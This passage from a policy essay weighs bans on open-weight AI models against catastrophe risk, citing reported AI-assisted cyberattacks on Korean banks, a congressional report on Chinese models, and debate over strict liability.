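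Defenders' lead starts when they get the model, which may be before it goes on public sale. Anthropic gave chosen defenders Mythos Preview about two months before it sold Fable to everyone. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that limits on such closed models can't keep their abilities from attackers for long, because open models are so close behind. That is a good reason to use the time well, but the lead still helps any organisation that repairs its systems before attackers get those abilities.

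### Will there be a warning before a catastrophe?

Alexander's advice depends on a limited disaster coming first. He raises the best counterargument himself, that bioterrorism is so rare and AI is advancing so fast that nobody may attempt an attack while AI is only moderately helpful.

This problem could be serious, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. If the danger doubles every two months, attacks would go from twice as deadly to a thousand times as deadly in about nine doublings, or 18 months. If somebody attempts an attack once every five years on average, the chance of at least one attempt in those 18 months is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26 percent. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well. If it tripled the rate, the chance would be about 59 percent, leaving a 41 percent chance of no warning from an attempted biological attack.

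He thinks hacking alone would be enough to get people's attention, and events in South Korea soon partly tested this. In late September and early October, attackers who apparently used AI agents broke into Korean banks and other financial firms. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) gives the regulator's count. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool with two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3, and the closed model Grok 4.6. Open weights clearly played a part, but the attacks might have succeeded without them.

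The public noticed the attacks, and demand deposits at the five largest banks fell by about 3 percent in 11 days (Park, 2026, *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*). President Lee Jae Myung said that people could now use AI to hack "with ease even without specialized skills" (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). But the banks mostly responded by hiring specialists and buying AI defences, and regulators considered loosening the rules that isolate banks' networks so that banks could use more of these defences. This looks more like the open letter's approach than the panicked ban Alexander had predicted. But he had imagined billions of dollars in damage, and these attacks may have been too small to provoke a ban.

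His plan also assumes that a ban would still work after the first disaster. Governments could stop companies under their control from publishing the next model, but they couldn't recall the ones people already had. An American ban wouldn't stop a Chinese release either. Waiting to impose a ban is therefore safer if the United States and China have agreed in advance how they will respond to a disaster.

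### What Washington had decided by December 2026

The White House chief of staff and the Treasury and commerce secretaries spent weeks debating whether to intervene. The administration backed off for the time being after Silicon Valley objected, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which cites the New York Times. In August the administration finished its voluntary framework for testing closed models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly excludes open models once they have been released. The exemption covers models that nobody can withdraw, though Moonshot was unlikely to join a voluntary American scheme anyway.

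The two congressional committees had been investigating American companies' use of Chinese models since April, and their chairs published the report on 20 November. They compared the models to Huawei's network equipment, which was cheap and worked well, but which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. Their main examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, which had signed the open letter, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them would take six months.

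The comparison with Huawei is only partly fair. Airbnb runs its models on computers in the United States, and the chairs agree that this greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. Alibaba also can't switch off Airbnb's copies. But the chairs are right that a model is harder to trace than a radio mast, because a company can alter it, rename it and build it into another product.

They made 12 recommendations, summarised in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They wanted the government to support American open-weight models, evaluate Chinese ones systematically and introduce an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. They also recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, while letting other businesses continue to use them. The chairs complained that there was no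 competitive American alternative. Amazon's release of Ergo on 1 December only partly changed that, because Ergo was still about three months behind the best Chinese model.

Lawmakers and others were also discussing strict liability, which would make AI developers pay for harm their models caused even if they had been careful. Kahn warns that this could curtail open-source AI. A closed provider can reduce what it owes by monitoring customers and blocking dangerous requests, but a company that has published its weights can't. American courts could also enforce judgments more easily against Amazon than against Moonshot. Strict liability could therefore discourage the American open models that the committee chairs want while leaving Chinese ones online.
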